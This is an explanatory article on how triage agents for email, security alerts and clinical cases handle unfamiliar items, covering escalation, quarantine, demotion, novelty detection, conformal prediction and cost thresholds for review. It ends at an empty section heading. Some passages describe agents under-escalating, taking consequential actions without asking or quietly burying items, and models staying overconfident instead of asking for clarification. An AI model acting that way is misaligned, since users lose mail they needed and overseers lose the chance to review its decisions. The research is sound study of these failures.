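# How triage agents should treat unfamiliar items whose importance they cannot judge

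## Triage agents and the three ways to handle an unfamiliar item

Triage is the sorting of cases by how soon they need attention. Ambulance crews and emergency departments use it to decide which patients to treat first, and other trades have borrowed the word from medicine for sorting any queue that is too long for the people handling it. Software now does much of this sorting. A *triage agent* is software that filters, routes or ranks incoming items on behalf of a person or an organisation. These items may be emails, security alerts, patients' messages or requests for help.

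A filter removes items from the queue before anyone sees them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function with two outputs, pass and suppress. (A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network for intrusions.) Routing sends an item to a particular person or team, and ranking puts the remaining items in order. The effects of these methods overlap. If an analyst reads only the top thirty alerts, ranking an alert four hundredth works much like filtering it out.

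A mailbox agent can do all of this with a few actions. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) describes a test inbox in which a language model receives twenty emails and a description of the user's preferences. For each email, the model must forward it to the user, draft a reply, archive it or flag it as urgent. The model has no action for holding an email and telling someone about it later.

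### What delegation changes

People who sort their own mail also make mistakes, but they see every sender and subject line. When an agent sorts the mail, the user sees only what the agent brings forward, and has no particular reason to look at the rest even if it is one click away.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as more than splitting up work, because authority and responsibility move with the task. Two of the properties it uses to classify tasks, verifiability and reversibility, are awkward for triage. Verifiability is how hard it is to check the outcome and how many resources checking takes. To check that an agent rightly set aside two hundred messages, somebody has to read them all, which is the job the user wanted to avoid. Reversibility is awkward because, although an archived email still exists and anyone can move it back, somebody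 has to notice it first, and before any deadline it carries.

The instructions don't help much either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people delegate in short, loose phrases, which leaves the agent considerable discretion about how to do the work. "Keep my inbox under control", for example, gives it almost no guidance on how to handle an odd message.

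The same thing happens in organisations with trained staff. In security operations centres, first-tier analysts or software either close an alert or pass it up for deeper analysis. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review. For email, Dana McKay of RMIT University predicted in comments to Information Age that an AI layer would become many people's default view of their mail and that "things not surfaced in that layer will be ignored". Users notice immediately when an agent shows them junk, which annoys them, but they may not learn that it buried something important until they face the consequences.

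### A letter from an unknown law firm

Suppose a mailbox agent has sorted one person's email for a year when a message arrives from a law firm. The user has no contacts there, and no earlier message mentions the firm. The message is short, refers to an attached document and asks for a response within ten days.

An email from an unfamiliar law firm could be the first notice of a lawsuit, news that a relative has died and left a will, a pitch for new clients, or a phishing message (a fraud that imitates a trusted sender) with a copied letterhead. The agent can't tell which from the user's history. The user might know within two seconds because a brother mentioned solicitors on the phone last week, but the mailbox contains no record of that call.

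If the letter matters and the agent files it among the newsletters, the agent has treated an important item as unimportant, which is a *miss*. If the letter is junk and the agent interrupts the user with it, the agent has treated an unimportant item as important, which is a *false alarm*. Doctors call these errors under-triage and over-triage.

Under-triage and over-triage describe how the item turned out, however sensible the agent's choice looked at the time. Trauma researchers use the terms the same way. *Undertriage in trauma* applies the first to patients with an Injury Severity Score above 15 who were not received by a trauma team. Doctors calculate that score from the injuries they eventually find, while the roadside crew has to decide quickly with limited information. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* counts a severely injured patient who went first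 to an ordinary hospital as under-triaged, and a patient with a minor injury who went to a trauma centre as over-triaged. The study deliberately favoured ambulance crews in one group: patients who had high-risk injuries, scored below 16 and survived more than 24 hours counted as correctly triaged wherever they went. The number of misses therefore depends partly on what people decide to count as important, and there is no equivalent of the injury score for a mailbox.

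### Why "false positive" is a trap

Statisticians normally call the two kinds of error false positives and false negatives. Those terms are confusing in triage because a "positive" is whatever the detector is designed to find, and different detectors are designed to find opposite things.

A spam filter looks for junk, so a false positive is a legitimate message that it flags as junk. The University of Pennsylvania defines the term this way for its mail users, and Microsoft's *How to handle legitimate emails getting blocked (false positives)* uses it the same way for business email. If the filter blocks a genuine letter from the law firm, mail administrators will call that a false positive. A trauma surgeon would call the matching error, mistaking a serious case for a minor one, a false negative.

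Security tools and email filters both look for malice, but their false positives have different consequences. NIST's *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, includes the definition "incorrectly classifying benign activity as malicious", which also nearly fits a legitimate email that gets blocked. In a security operations centre, an analyst reviews the flagged activity, so the error wastes the analyst's time, whereas a mail filter moves suspected malice out of sight, so the same error hides a message the user wanted.

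| Field | A "positive" is | Usual name for a miss | Usual name for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | junk or a threat | false positive | false negative |
| Trauma care | a severe injury | false negative, under-triage | false positive, over-triage |
| Security alerts | malicious activity | false negative | false positive |

"Miss" and "false alarm" mean the same thing in all three rows, but "false alarm" is too mild a term for one event in the email row. If a phishing message reaches the inbox and the user acts on it, it does more harm than wasting a glance, and the law firm's letter may be a phishing message.

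### Escalate, quarantine or demote

An agent that cannot judge the letter's importance still has to put it somewhere. Its options differ in whether it tells a person about the letter and by when someone will look at it.

To *escalate* an item is to show it to a person immediately. For the letter, the agent might send a notification to the user's phone with the sender, the deadline and a note that it cannot tell how much the letter matters.

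To *quarantine* an item is to set it aside where it can be recovered, and either notify someone or set a time for review. Nobody has to stop what they are doing, but the letter comes up again by a known date. Quarantine helps only if that date leaves the user time to act. A weekly digest would reach the user with at least three of the ten days left, but a monthly one could easily come too late.

To *demote by default* is to rank an unfamiliar item low and ask nobody to look at it. Agents often do this without making anything like a decision. Suppose the agent scores messages by their similarity to mail the user has opened. The letter resembles none of that mail, so it gets a low score and ranks low.

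These policies concern items, while the literature on AI agents mostly discusses actions. Mittal and colleagues use *under-escalation* for an agent that takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and *over-escalation* for one that asks when it should have carried on. A triage agent can under-escalate while appearing to do nothing, for example by filing the letter and letting the ten days run out.

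Product names are a poor guide to which policy is in force. Microsoft's email protection has a feature called quarantine, whose notices list each held message's sender, subject and date. That would probably be enough for the user to spot the law firm. An administrator can have the notices sent every four hours, daily or weekly, but two of the default policies, AdminOnlyAccessPolicy and DefaultFullAccessPolicy, send none. Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations* adds that notices are also off in any new policy an administrator creates by typed command, unless the command turns them on. Even with notices on, one setting leaves out both mail from blocked senders and anything the filter held as bulk mail.

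According to Microsoft's *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365*, the system keeps suspected spam and phishing for 15 or 30 days by default, depending on the policy, and nobody can recover a message after it expires. If no notice goes out and no administrator is scheduled to review the held mail, quarantine amounts to demotion. In one respect it is worse, because a message at the bottom of an ordinary inbox at least stays there. By default, only administrators can open mail that the filter marks as high-confidence phishing, so a user who went looking for the letter could not read it.

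iPhones combine the three approaches differently. Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone* describes an optional setting in iOS 26 that moves texts from unknown senders to a separate list. A badge shows that the list has new messages but not what they are, and the phone sets no time for review. The setting therefore does a little more than demote a message but less than quarantine it. However, time-sensitive messages, including verification codes and urgent requests, trigger notifications by default. Any message that the user's settings allow to notify also appears in the main conversation list for eight hours before it moves to the separate one. The options vary by country. A text from the law firm would get something close to escalation if the phone classed it as time-sensitive. If the phone classed it as a promotion and the user had turned off alerts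 for promotions, the badge would be the only sign of it.

Different settings favour different policies. Escalation is the usual answer in trauma care, where a crew can drive a worrying patient to a trauma centre, and in first-tier security work, where senior analysts can review doubtful alerts. Quarantine is used mainly in workplace email, where administrators can manage the quarantine. Demotion is the usual policy in consumer inboxes and message lists, including newer ones such as Gmail's AI Inbox. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* explains that AI Inbox identifies important people by signals such as how often the user emails them. Security teams also demote when a filter suppresses alerts before they reach the analysts' queue, so a single alert system can escalate at one stage and demote at another.

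### Three kinds of ignorance

A triage agent may be unable to judge an item in different situations, which call for different remedies. In machine learning, a model that may decline to answer is called a model with a *reject option*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a pair, a predictor h and a rejector r. For an item x, the combined model returns the prediction h(x) if the rejector accepts the item, and otherwise returns ∅, meaning no prediction. This definition doesn't specify what happens to the item afterwards, so a designer can have ∅ trigger a phone alert, send the item to a holding folder or put it at the bottom of the list.

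Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons to reject an item. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of the space of possible items. The classes may overlap there, so that items with the same visible features belong to different classes. Or the type of model may be too simple, as when it draws a straight line between classes that a curve divides. More training data would not fix either problem. An *ambiguous item* is one of a familiar kind that lies close to the boundary between two classes. If the user received legal mail every week, half of it real business and half advertising in the same dry style, the new letter would be ambiguous. A further feature that separates the two groups, such as a case number, would help.

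*Novelty rejection* applies when an item is too unlike anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) draws the same distinction and places novel items where there was little or no training data. An *unfamiliar item* is one so unlike those the agent has learned from that the agent's estimate of its importance is unreliable. The causes that Hendrickx and colleagues list all have counterparts in a mailbox. No training set contains every situation. Someone may have built the item to mislead the model, as a phisher does. A faulty sensor can produce nonsense, much as a garbled attachment might. The world also changes, as when the user buys a house and new kinds of mail arrive. More examples would help with unfamiliar items, but the agent has none when the first such item arrives.

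An agent can also identify an item correctly and still be unable to judge its importance, because the *user's stakes are unknown*. Suppose an agent trained on millions of legal documents correctly classifies the attachment, with near certainty, as a notice to anyone owed money by a dead man's estate. It still can't tell whether the user ever lent the man money. A rule that rejects only when the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold would not reject this notice, because the model's confidence about the type of document is high and justified.

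Researchers on language-model agents have run into the same gap. Uncertainty is usually divided into *aleatoric* (chance or noise that more data would not remove) and *epistemic* (what the model has yet to learn). *Position* (2025) argues that this split does not fit agents that deal with users, who often leave their requests underspecified, and that such agents should ask clarifying questions as well as output a number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports proposals to treat what users leave unsaid as a separate category from gaps in the model's knowledge. Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. *Position* lists one school that includes whatever error the best model of a given type would still make, and another that excludes errors due to too simple a type of model. The first would include the error that remains when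 the best straight line is used to separate curved classes, and the second would not. For triage, it seems more useful to ask whether a better feature, more examples, or a word from the user would remove the ignorance.

The law firm's letter is unfamiliar in this mailbox, and the agent also doesn't know what the user has at stake in it. A better model of legal mail would resolve the unfamiliarity, but the agent still wouldn't know about the brother's phone call.

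## How an agent can tell that an item is unfamiliar

A rejector most commonly uses the predictor's own confidence to decide which items to turn away. The agent scores each decision, usually by the probability of the class it has chosen, and keeps the decision only if the score reaches a threshold. Letting a model decide some cases and abstain on the rest is called *selective prediction*.

*GLiDE* (2026) gives the two standard measures of such a rule. *Coverage* is the share of items whose confidence p̂ reaches the threshold τ, so it is the share that the agent decides without a person. *Selective risk* is the share of those decisions that are wrong:

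Coverage(τ) = (items with p̂ ≥ τ) / (all items)

Risk(τ) = (wrong decisions with p̂ ≥ τ) / (items with p̂ ≥ τ)

Suppose a mailbox agent sorts 1,000 emails. With the threshold τ at 0.90, it decides 700 of them and gets 14 wrong, so coverage is 70% and risk is 2%. With τ at 0.97, it decides 500 and gets 5 wrong. Risk falls to 1%, but the user now has to look at 500 emails instead of 300. A stricter threshold usually lowers risk in this way, but not always. If the wrong decisions have the highest scores, raising τ removes only correct decisions at first, and risk goes up.

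Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 decision models on cases of people describing their symptoms, 233 of them synthetic and 10,000 real. Decision models return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The models tested were not good enough for full triage. The best results were 72.1% correct on the synthetic cases and 56.1% agreement with an existing algorithm on the real ones. The models were better at judging whether someone was having an emergency. Given only demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers to red-flag questions, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.87, meaning it would score a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency 87% of the time. At a 5% error margin, it could determine whether there was an emergency for about half of users.

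Bontrup concludes that such models could shorten symptom questionnaires but should not replace triage engines. That seems right, since the other half of users still need the longer route, and a single error figure combines false alarms with missed emergencies.

The same probability threshold can also correspond to quite different error rates in different models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave 13 decision models 1,273 four-option exam questions. Among answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.71% to 12.77% across models. If the probabilities had been accurate, it would have stayed below about 10%.

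A model can also have good *calibration* on average, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and still be overconfident about one kind of item. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) tested two decision models whose probabilities, pooled over all the fields in the reports, were off by only 0.022 and 0.026 on average. But when asked whether a cancer had invaded bone, one model gave an average probability of 0.845 and was right half the time. It consistently mapped a finding to the wrong answer, so its confidence stayed high and a confidence threshold would have let most of these errors through. Similarly, a mailbox agent that is well calibrated on thousands of newsletters could be wrong about every letter from a solicitor with little effect on its average calibration.

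### Why a strange item can score high

Checking for low confidence catches ambiguous items, because a good classifier gives them probabilities near 0.5 and any sensible threshold sends them to a person. The check may miss unfamiliar items, because an ordinary classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among the classes it knows and can't assign any of it to "none of these".

An example with two classes shows the problem. Suppose the agent scores each email on how personal its wording is (the horizontal axis) and how much legal language it contains (the vertical axis). In the training mail, routine newsletters cluster around (−2, 0) and important personal mail around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The clusters differ only in how personal the wording is, so the best classifier ignores legal language. If the two classes are equally common, an email at horizontal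 position x has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4x)) of being important.

| Email | Position | Probability of "important" | Distance to nearest cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary newsletter | (−2, 0.5) | 0.03% | 0.5 |
| An ambiguous email | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.0 |
| The law firm's letter | (−1.5, 9) | 0.25% | 9.0 |

With a confidence threshold of 95%, the agent asks about the ambiguous email but files the law firm's letter, which it classifies as routine with 99.75% confidence. The legal language makes the letter unfamiliar but doesn't affect the probability, because legal language never helped to separate the classes in the training mail.

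Hendrickx and colleagues draw the same contrast in a two-class figure. Ambiguity rejection rejects items in a strip on either side of the classifier's boundary. Novelty rejection, which older papers also call distance or outlier rejection, rejects items outside a line drawn around the training data. An unfamiliar item might fall in the strip, but only by chance.

Adding more classes doesn't help a classifier recognize unfamiliar items. Many classifiers give each class a raw score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose one email scores 9, 4 and 3 for three classes, and another scores −1, −6 and −7. The top class gets about 99% in both cases, although the first email fits a class well and the second fits none of them.

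Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, work this out for systems that rank candidate answers. They write the score of candidate d for case x as

s(d | x) = b(x) + r(d | x)

where b(x) is a level that all the candidates for that case share and r(d | x) is what distinguishes one from another. Subtracting the runner-up's score from the leader's cancels b(x), and so does any other comparison among the candidates whose weights add up to zero. That is useful for deciding whether the leader is right. It is harmful for deciding whether any candidate is right, because the evidence that nothing fits may be in b(x).

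One test used a search model that matched 300 scientific claims against 5,183 abstracts, with some abstracts hidden so that some claims had no relevant abstract to find. The gap between the top two scores was a better guide than the top score to whether the top-ranked abstract was relevant, but it was the worst of three signals for whether any relevant abstract remained.

The raw top score is not a safe substitute, because the level shared by all the scores also changes for reasons unrelated to fit. Clinicians use a program called Exomiser to rank genes that might explain a patient's findings, and for ultra-rare diseases its top scores had no usable threshold. Selecting cases by the gap between the top two scores worked better, with 29.0% accuracy in the tenth of cases selected, compared with 13.3% overall. Jiang and colleagues also prove that unlabelled scores alone are not enough to tell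 whether switching from the top score to the gap will help, so someone has to check a sample of the answers.

Their rare-disease results show how far performance can fall on unusual cases. Across 2,000 patient records, eight small open-weight language models ranked the right disease first for roughly 40% of patients with less rare conditions. For patients with ultra-rare conditions, no model did so more than 4.6% of the time, and the models' stated confidence stayed far too high.

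If a model is right on a fraction p of cases and answers a fraction c, its accuracy on those answers cannot exceed p/c. Even with a perfect confidence score, the smaller models could have reached at most 46% accuracy when answering a tenth of the ultra-rare cases. The larger models were right on 15.8% to 22.4% of cases, so this limit did not constrain them here. A rare disease is only a rough stand-in for an unfamiliar item, because a model may have read a great deal about a condition that few people have.

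### Distance and density

A novelty detector measures how far an item lies from past data, without using the classes. For email, the agent first turns each old message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. When a new message arrives, the agent computes its embedding and measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest old message. To set a threshold, it computes the same distance for a few thousand ordinary messages that it had held back, and takes the value that only 1% of them exceed. It flags any new message whose distance exceeds this threshold as unfamiliar.

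In the sketch, the distance to the nearest cluster centre serves the same purpose. A threshold of 3 flags about 1% of ordinary mail. It also flags the law firm's letter, at 9.0, but not the ambiguous email, at 2.0, whereas the confidence threshold flagged the email and not the letter.

Density methods fit a probability distribution to the old mail and flag messages that fall in regions where it has low density. Unlike a single distance threshold, they can allow for some clusters being tighter than others. Bank statements are nearly identical, so a slightly odd one deserves suspicion, whereas messages from friends vary widely. However, densities are hard to estimate when an embedding has hundreds of dimensions.

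Both methods depend heavily on the features. If the embedding mostly reflects tone, the letter may sit close to the bank's formal correspondence and look unremarkable. If the agent adds the sender's address, the letter stands out, but so does every receipt from a new shop. Phishers try to look familiar, so a good copy of a known newsletter lies close to the real ones.

A detector of this kind can run as a filter in front of the classifier, an arrangement Hendrickx and colleagues call a *separated rejector*. An engineer can add the filter to an existing system without retraining anything, and it is clear why the system rejected an item. But the filter has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, so it normally catches only novel items. Catching ambiguous items requires a *dependent rejector*, which uses the classifier's output. An agent that must handle both novel and ambiguous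 items probably needs the filter first and a confidence threshold after it.

### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several classifiers on different random samples of the same mail and compare their answers. They tend to agree on items that resemble many of the training examples, but may disagree on items that resemble none, because little in the data constrains their answers.

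Suppose five classifiers estimate the probability that an email is important. For an ambiguous email they might return 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.53. For an unfamiliar one they might return 0.05, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.30. An agent can tell the two emails apart by the spread of the estimates but not by their average, which is 0.50 for both.

But models trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps. In the two-class sketch, each of the five models would give the vertical axis some small weight by chance, and all five would still class the letter as routine unless one of those weights was large.

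Disagreement is therefore good evidence of error, but agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) quantifies this for a single model, using questions whose true probabilities follow from counts in the text, such as the contents of a bag. If a model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of four colours, and its four probabilities add up to 1.3 instead of 1, they must be off by at least 0.3/4 = 0.075 on average. If they add up to exactly 1, all four may still be wrong.

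Running one model repeatedly has the same weakness. Freyer and colleagues put their questions to each decision model three times, and the models gave the same answer every time on 92.30% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. The most accurate model got only 89.08% right, so some of the consistent answers were wrong.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true label. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) describes the usual method, which starts with a calibration set of labelled items that the model did not train on. Each item gets a *non-conformity score* of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score means the model gave the true label a low probability.

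The designer then picks a tolerable error rate α. With n calibration items, the cutoff q is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 99 items and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new item includes every label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. An email with a 95% chance of being important gets the set {important}. One with a 55% chance gets {important, routine}, and the agent should hand it over.

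The guarantee is that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The 90% guarantee holds however poor the model is, though a poor model produces large, unhelpful sets. If the new item comes from the same source as the 99 calibration items, its score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the combined scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90.

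The 90% figure holds only if the calibration items and the new one are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Suppose an agent calibrated on last year's mail, and then the user buys a house and letters from surveyors start to arrive. The condition fails, so the 90% figure has no basis for those letters, and nothing in the output shows this.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all items, so coverage can still be very low for a rare class, which in triage is usually the one that matters. Singh and colleagues ran 3,150 experiments on 15 datasets in which one class was less common than the other, sometimes far less, as with card fraud. They note that a method can meet a 90% target by covering 96% of the common class and under 1% of the rare one.

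The standard fix is *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which computes a separate cutoff for each class. It raised coverage of the rare class by 61.7 percentage points on average, but it needs labelled examples of each class. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine known important emails, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of examples, and the usual convention is then to include "important" in every set. The method can't compute a cutoff for unfamiliar items at all, because they don't form a class and have no past examples.

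The set is empty when no label qualifies. Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of an atypical item and send the item to a person, as they do when the set has two labels. With their score, an empty set is a limited test of novelty, because two probabilities that add up to 1 can both miss their cutoffs only when the model is somewhat undecided. The law firm's letter in the sketch, which the model rated 99.75% routine, would get the set {routine}. For an empty set to signal novelty, the score has to measure something else, such as the item's distance to the nearest calibration items with the label being tested.

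### Uncertainty estimates from language-model agents

When a language model reads the mail, the software can get signs that an item is unfamiliar from the model itself. It can check the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced (*token probabilities*), ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the model several times and see whether the answers agree.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) compared these signals in agents that diagnose patients. The aim was to accept as many cases as possible without a clinician's review while keeping 98% of the accepted diagnoses correct. Token probabilities did not reach that target at any threshold. Stated confidence reached it, but so many cases had the same high score that the share accepted ranged from 39.56% to 60.44% over 2,000 random tie-breakings.

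The paper proposes checking, when the agent submits its diagnosis, whether the evidence gathered is sufficient. This gave a stable 59.53% and was as accurate on accepted cases as agreement over five runs, without the extra consultations. When half of all cases were accepted, 96.59% of the misdiagnoses were in the half sent to clinicians. That is a strong result for patients like those in the test, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for patients less like them.

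A model can also be underconfident on some material and overconfident on other material. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) audited decision models on emergency-department notes and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written so that shortcuts such as matching words lead to wrong answers. Confidence was too low on the notes and too high on HANS. Rescaling the probabilities corrected both problems, but each correction relied on labelled examples from that dataset, which an agent doesn't have for an unfamiliar item.

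One model's accuracy rose from 0.713 to 0.967 when the audit reworded its question to ask whether a patient needed immediate life-saving care and to state that urgent cases did not count. A small model in the same audit had a calibration error of only 0.025 because it answered "false" to 85% of the cases, but it missed two thirds of the most severe emergencies.

Designers can also include "I don't know" among the model's possible answers. *GLiDE* distinguishes this option from a threshold, which is a rule that the surrounding software applies afterwards, because the model has to learn from training examples when to choose "I don't know". Even with such an option, the model may not choose it in time. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), an agent could assign probability to each of 12 diseases and to "none of them". For one patient with multiple sclerosis and a severe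 headache, it assigned 0.79 to bleeding around the brain, and "none" became the most probable answer only after a normal head scan.

Models seem to be especially poor at noticing that information is missing. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) gave five models 135 triage decisions with four possible actions, including asking for clarification. Clarification was the right choice in 37 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in none of them, Jev and DeepSeek Flash in three each, GPT Luna in four and GPT Sol in ten. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research on question answering, where large models tend to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the supplied context is insufficient.

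When an agent takes several steps, accurate confidence at each step doesn't determine how much to trust the outcome. Suppose a mailbox agent looks up the law firm and then reads the attachment, and each step is right 90% of the time. Both steps are right 90% of the time if their errors always coincide, but only 80% of the time if they never do.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built around 120 papers, also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. An agent that investigates an odd message for a long time could therefore reach a confident verdict that deserves less trust than its first impression.

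### Strange items and important ones

Even a perfect novelty detector would not tell the agent whether an item is important, because strangeness and importance are separate properties. Suppose a user gets 700 emails a week, five of them unfamiliar, and only one of those five matters, a law firm's letter about a lawsuit. A detector that catches all five and flags 1% of the ordinary mail produces about twelve flags, only one of which matters. The typical unfamiliar email is a receipt from a new shop or a pitch from a company the user has never heard of. The detector cannot rank the law firm's letter above these by importance, since a badly garbled advertisement may differ more from past mail than the letter does.

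Important items can also look ordinary. A colleague who writes every day might add two lines to an old thread, saying that the contract has to be signed tonight. The sender, subject and style match past mail. The classifier gives "routine" a high probability, five classifiers agree, and the conformal set contains only one label. A novelty threshold strict enough to flag this message would also flag hundreds of others.

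## Choosing an action when mistakes cost unequal amounts

A triage agent that is unsure how important an item is can ask a person, which takes some of that person's time whether or not the item matters. It can also act alone, which does harm only if the agent is wrong, but that harm may be large. The better choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how the harm from a mistake compares with the time spent asking.

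### The cost threshold

Call the cost of a review c_l, the cost of a wrong decision c_w, and the agent's chance of being right r. Asking costs c_l, and acting alone costs (1 − r)c_w on average. The agent should therefore escalate when c_l is less than (1 − r)c_w, which rearranges to

r < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a review takes 3 minutes and a mistake wastes an hour, an agent should act without a review only when it is more than 95% sure it is right (1 − 3/60). Acting when 90% sure would lose 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask for a review, but at 98% the average loss falls to 1.2 minutes and it should go ahead.

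The engineer C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that recognise written characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow put it in a more general form, with a rejection threshold

t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

where W_e, W_r and W_c are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct decision. The machine hands over a character when the most probable reading has a probability below 1 − t. If correct decisions are free, t equals c_l/c_w and the two rules are the same. When there are only two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so an agent should never ask if a review costs more than half as much as a mistake.

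Chow also worked out how many mistakes a stricter threshold prevents. Suppose that lowering t from 5% to 4% makes an agent hand over another 3% of all items. Each of those items had a 4% to 5% chance of error, so the change prevents mistakes on 0.12% to 0.15% of all items. A person has to review 20 to 25 extra items for every mistake prevented. Adding up such steps gives the agent's total error rate from its rejection rates alone, without anyone checking its answers. But the total is correct only if the agent's probabilities are, so it can't reveal mistakes on items the agent is wrongly sure about.

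In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the rule again for language-model agents and show that an agent that overstates its chance of being right in effect lowers its threshold by the same amount. With the figures above, an agent that is overconfident by 4 percentage points would act when its true chance of being right was only 91%. Each such decision avoids a 3-minute review but loses an average of 5.4 minutes to mistakes.

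Researchers disagree about how much this dependence on good probabilities matters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent only has to know which side of the threshold it is on. If the threshold is 80%, the agent should act the same way whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too.

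*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds should help an agent that is consistently overconfident about one familiar kind of mail. But like Mondrian conformal prediction, they require past examples of each class, so they can't help with unfamiliar items.

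### Unequal errors and fallible reviewers

Chow's rule gives every mistake the same cost, but a miss usually costs far more than a false alarm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies unequal costs to a classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The paper's illustrative costs are 100 units for missing a hot day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review.

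If the reviewer is always right, the classifier should hand over a day it calls safe whenever the chance of error is above 1/100, but a day it calls hot only when that chance is above 1/3. It therefore needs a different confidence threshold for each label.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and those mistakes cost as much as the classifier's. If p is the chance that the day is hot and e is the reviewer's error rate, then

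cost of review = c_l + e × [p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)]

Suppose the classifier calls a day safe, but the day has a 2% chance of being hot. Acting on the prediction costs 0.02 × 100 = 2 units on average, and a perfect review costs 1 unit. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the review costs 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 2.94), or about 1.5 units, and is still worthwhile. If the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the review costs about 2.5 units, so it is better to act on the prediction without review.

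When all errors cost the same, the formula simply lowers the earlier threshold by the reviewer's error rate:

r < 1 − e − c_l/c_w

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives an equivalent threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. With the 3-minute review and the one-hour mistake, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the threshold from 95% to 85%. Shaikh also proves a limit on the extra loss from using estimated probabilities. The limit depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, and Shaikh concludes that improving calibration helps more than improving the routing rule.

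Review can make decisions worse. Yu and colleagues show that it raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on the items handed over. Their rule penalized misses heavily, so it handed over many days that were probably safe. The classifier was already right on about 93% of the days handed over. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time therefore lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

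Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so cost is the better measure here. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, the policy's cost was 1.994 units a day if it was based on a perfect reviewer and 1.563 if it was based on the true error rate. Using the true error rate also reduced the share of days sent for review from 44.0% to 36.8%. But a classifier with no reviewer, set to raise the alarm at a lower probability, had a cost of only 0.596. If the available reviewer is poor and false alarms do little harm, it may be better to have the agent raise the alarm more readily than to have it ask for review.

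Singh and colleagues found a similar limit in their benchmark of conformal methods, which also assigned a cost to reviews. They report that, in their standard setting, review reduced total cost only while the reviewer's error rate stayed below 18%. They also calculated the highest review cost at which asking was still worthwhile. With a false alarm costing 1 unit, this maximum rose from 0.82 to 4.35 units as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50.

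Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers who were equally likely to err on every case. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard cases, and an item unfamiliar to the agent may be hard for them too. A mailbox agent's user is better placed than most reviewers, because they often know facts the agent lacks.

### Adding quarantine as a third action

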